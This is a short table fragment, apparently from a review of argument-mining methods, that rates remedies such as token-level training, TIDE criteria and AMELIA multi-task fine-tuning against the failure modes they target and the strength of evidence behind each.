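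| The model can't separate an argument from the words around it | token-level training | higher accuracy, but no consistently smaller losses | weak |
| The prompt's idea of an argument differs from the corpus | refined criteria (TIDE) | gains within the same corpora, some within the range of chance | weak |
| One model must handle several tasks | fine-tuning on all of them (AMELIA) | as good as separate models on held-out parts of the same corpora | good for this purpose, none for new text |
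| The model still finds an argument after the reason is gone | training on label-changing edits | not tested in any of these studies | none |
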